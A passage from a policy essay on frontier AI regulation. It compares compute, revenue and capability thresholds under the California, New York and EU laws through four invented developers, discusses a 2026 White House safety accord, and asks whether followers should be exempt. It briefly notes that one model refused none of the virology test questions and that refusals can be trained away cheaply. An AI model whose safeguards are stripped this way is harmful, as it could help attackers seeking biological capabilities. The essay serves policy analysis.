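A developer four months behind the leader would still exceed both compute thresholds if it trained its model in much the same way, so compute tests can work for close followers. They miss developers that are much further behind or unusually efficient. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European threshold, and it refused none of the virology questions in Meta's tests.

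California plans to review its definitions every year to keep up with the frontier, and its Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Raising the compute threshold would exempt companies whose large models have become ordinary, but it would also exempt developers behind the frontier sooner. A threshold of 10²⁷ operations would never have covered the model in this example.

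### Four developers with the same dangerous capability

The table applies each test to four invented developers. All of their models have crossed the same biological threshold.

| Developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Level with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company with a trailing model ($50 billion in revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 12 months behind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
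| Small company with an efficient model ($100 million, 8 × 10²⁴, 1 month behind) | No | No | No | Nearly |
| Chinese open-weight developer ($300 million, 5 × 10²⁵, 4 months behind) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Company that fine-tunes another's model ($2 billion, 5 × 10²⁴ of its own, 6 months behind) | No | No | Yes | No |

In California and New York, only the rich company must publish and follow a framework. The EU also presumes that the company's model has systemic risk, although the company could try to contest this because it is a year behind the frontier.

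The small company is closest to the frontier and has none of these duties. The Commission could designate its model based on the model's capabilities, but officials would first have to notice the model.

The Chinese developer falls below both the compute and revenue thresholds in the American laws. The EU's act covers the developer if it offers the model there, and the act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of the developer's revenue, or $9 million. The Commission could restrict the model's distribution in Europe, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. The voluntary commitments that Chinese companies signed in 2024 would not fill this gap, since they contain no capability thresholds.

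The fine-tuner is the hardest to classify. Suppose its base model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. California law counts both the original training and the fine-tuning toward the threshold for a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold, so the fine-tuner is probably not covered.

In Europe, a company that modifies a model takes on the original provider's role if the change is significant. Under the usual test, described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. Microsoft's framework uses the same fraction. The fine-tuner used only 2.5%, so it would not normally take on that role. If it could not be expected to know or estimate the original figure,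 the threshold would instead be a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it exceeds. Its duties could therefore depend on how much the original provider had disclosed. Neither threshold would cover someone who only trained away a model's refusals, because that takes far less compute.

New York considered a test aimed more directly at developers behind the frontier. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This could have reached a small, efficient company that trained its model on a frontier model's answers. The final law omits the clause, which would have been difficult to enforce because distillation is hard to prove.

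### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring an outside auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That deadline is 31 December, and those for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

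The accord applies only to companies that sign it, so a developer behind the frontier can avoid it. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among the six signatories. Some signatories have weak frameworks, and outside auditors could help there. xAI's auditor, for example, might see the thresholds that the company has not published. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but Nvidia's framework had no capability threshold to enforce in December 2025, and none of the commitments reported so far adds one.

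Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Bills to regulate frontier developers were still pending in Congress in early December.

Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. If those challenges succeeded and the accord remained voluntary, American followers would again face little legal penalty for breaking a safety promise.

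### Should the law spare followers?

California's legislature deliberately spared developers behind the frontier, and its findings refer to the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Lawmakers also narrowed the bill before passing it. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis records that, to meet opponents' concerns, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits. New York narrowed its law too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

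Cost is a good reason for some exemptions. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 5% of revenue from a company that brings in $100 million and 0.01% from one that brings in $50 billion. A rule like that could drive small developers out of the market and leave customers with fewer choices and higher prices. It could also protect the leaders from the competitors most likely to undercut them.

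An if-then rule already places little burden on most developers behind the frontier whose models are harmless, because they pay for little more than testing. Lawmakers can reduce that cost too. The EU's Code, for instance, lets small companies submit less detailed reports and get help with some of the work. An exemption for small companies goes further, because a company keeps it even after its model crosses the capability threshold.

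The safety floor is the main reason not to do this. In the earlier example of five equal models, where 30% of attackers would not switch to an unguarded one, a law that covered four developers and exempted the fifth would reduce the yearly risk only from 2% to 1.46%. Covering the fifth would reduce it by another 1.26 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from covering the other four.

That calculation assumes that the law can reach the fifth developer. If the unguarded model is a foreign open-weight one that people have already downloaded, extending the law to a small domestic company may achieve little. The case for covering followers is therefore strongest for capabilities that no unguarded model has yet reached. In another finding, California's lawmakers warn that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future,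 and that the state may then need more legislation.

Such legislation could use compute to decide which developers must test their models and capability to decide which must do more. Every developer above a fairly low compute threshold would run a few standard tests, and any whose model scored close to one already judged dangerous would have to add safeguards or show that its model was safe. This would cover the rich company, the Chinese developer and, with a low enough threshold, the small company. To cover the fine-tuner, the law would also have to count the compute used to train the base model. Regulators would need to keep the tests current and stop developers from training on them, which would take more staff than the EU's evaluation unit had in July.
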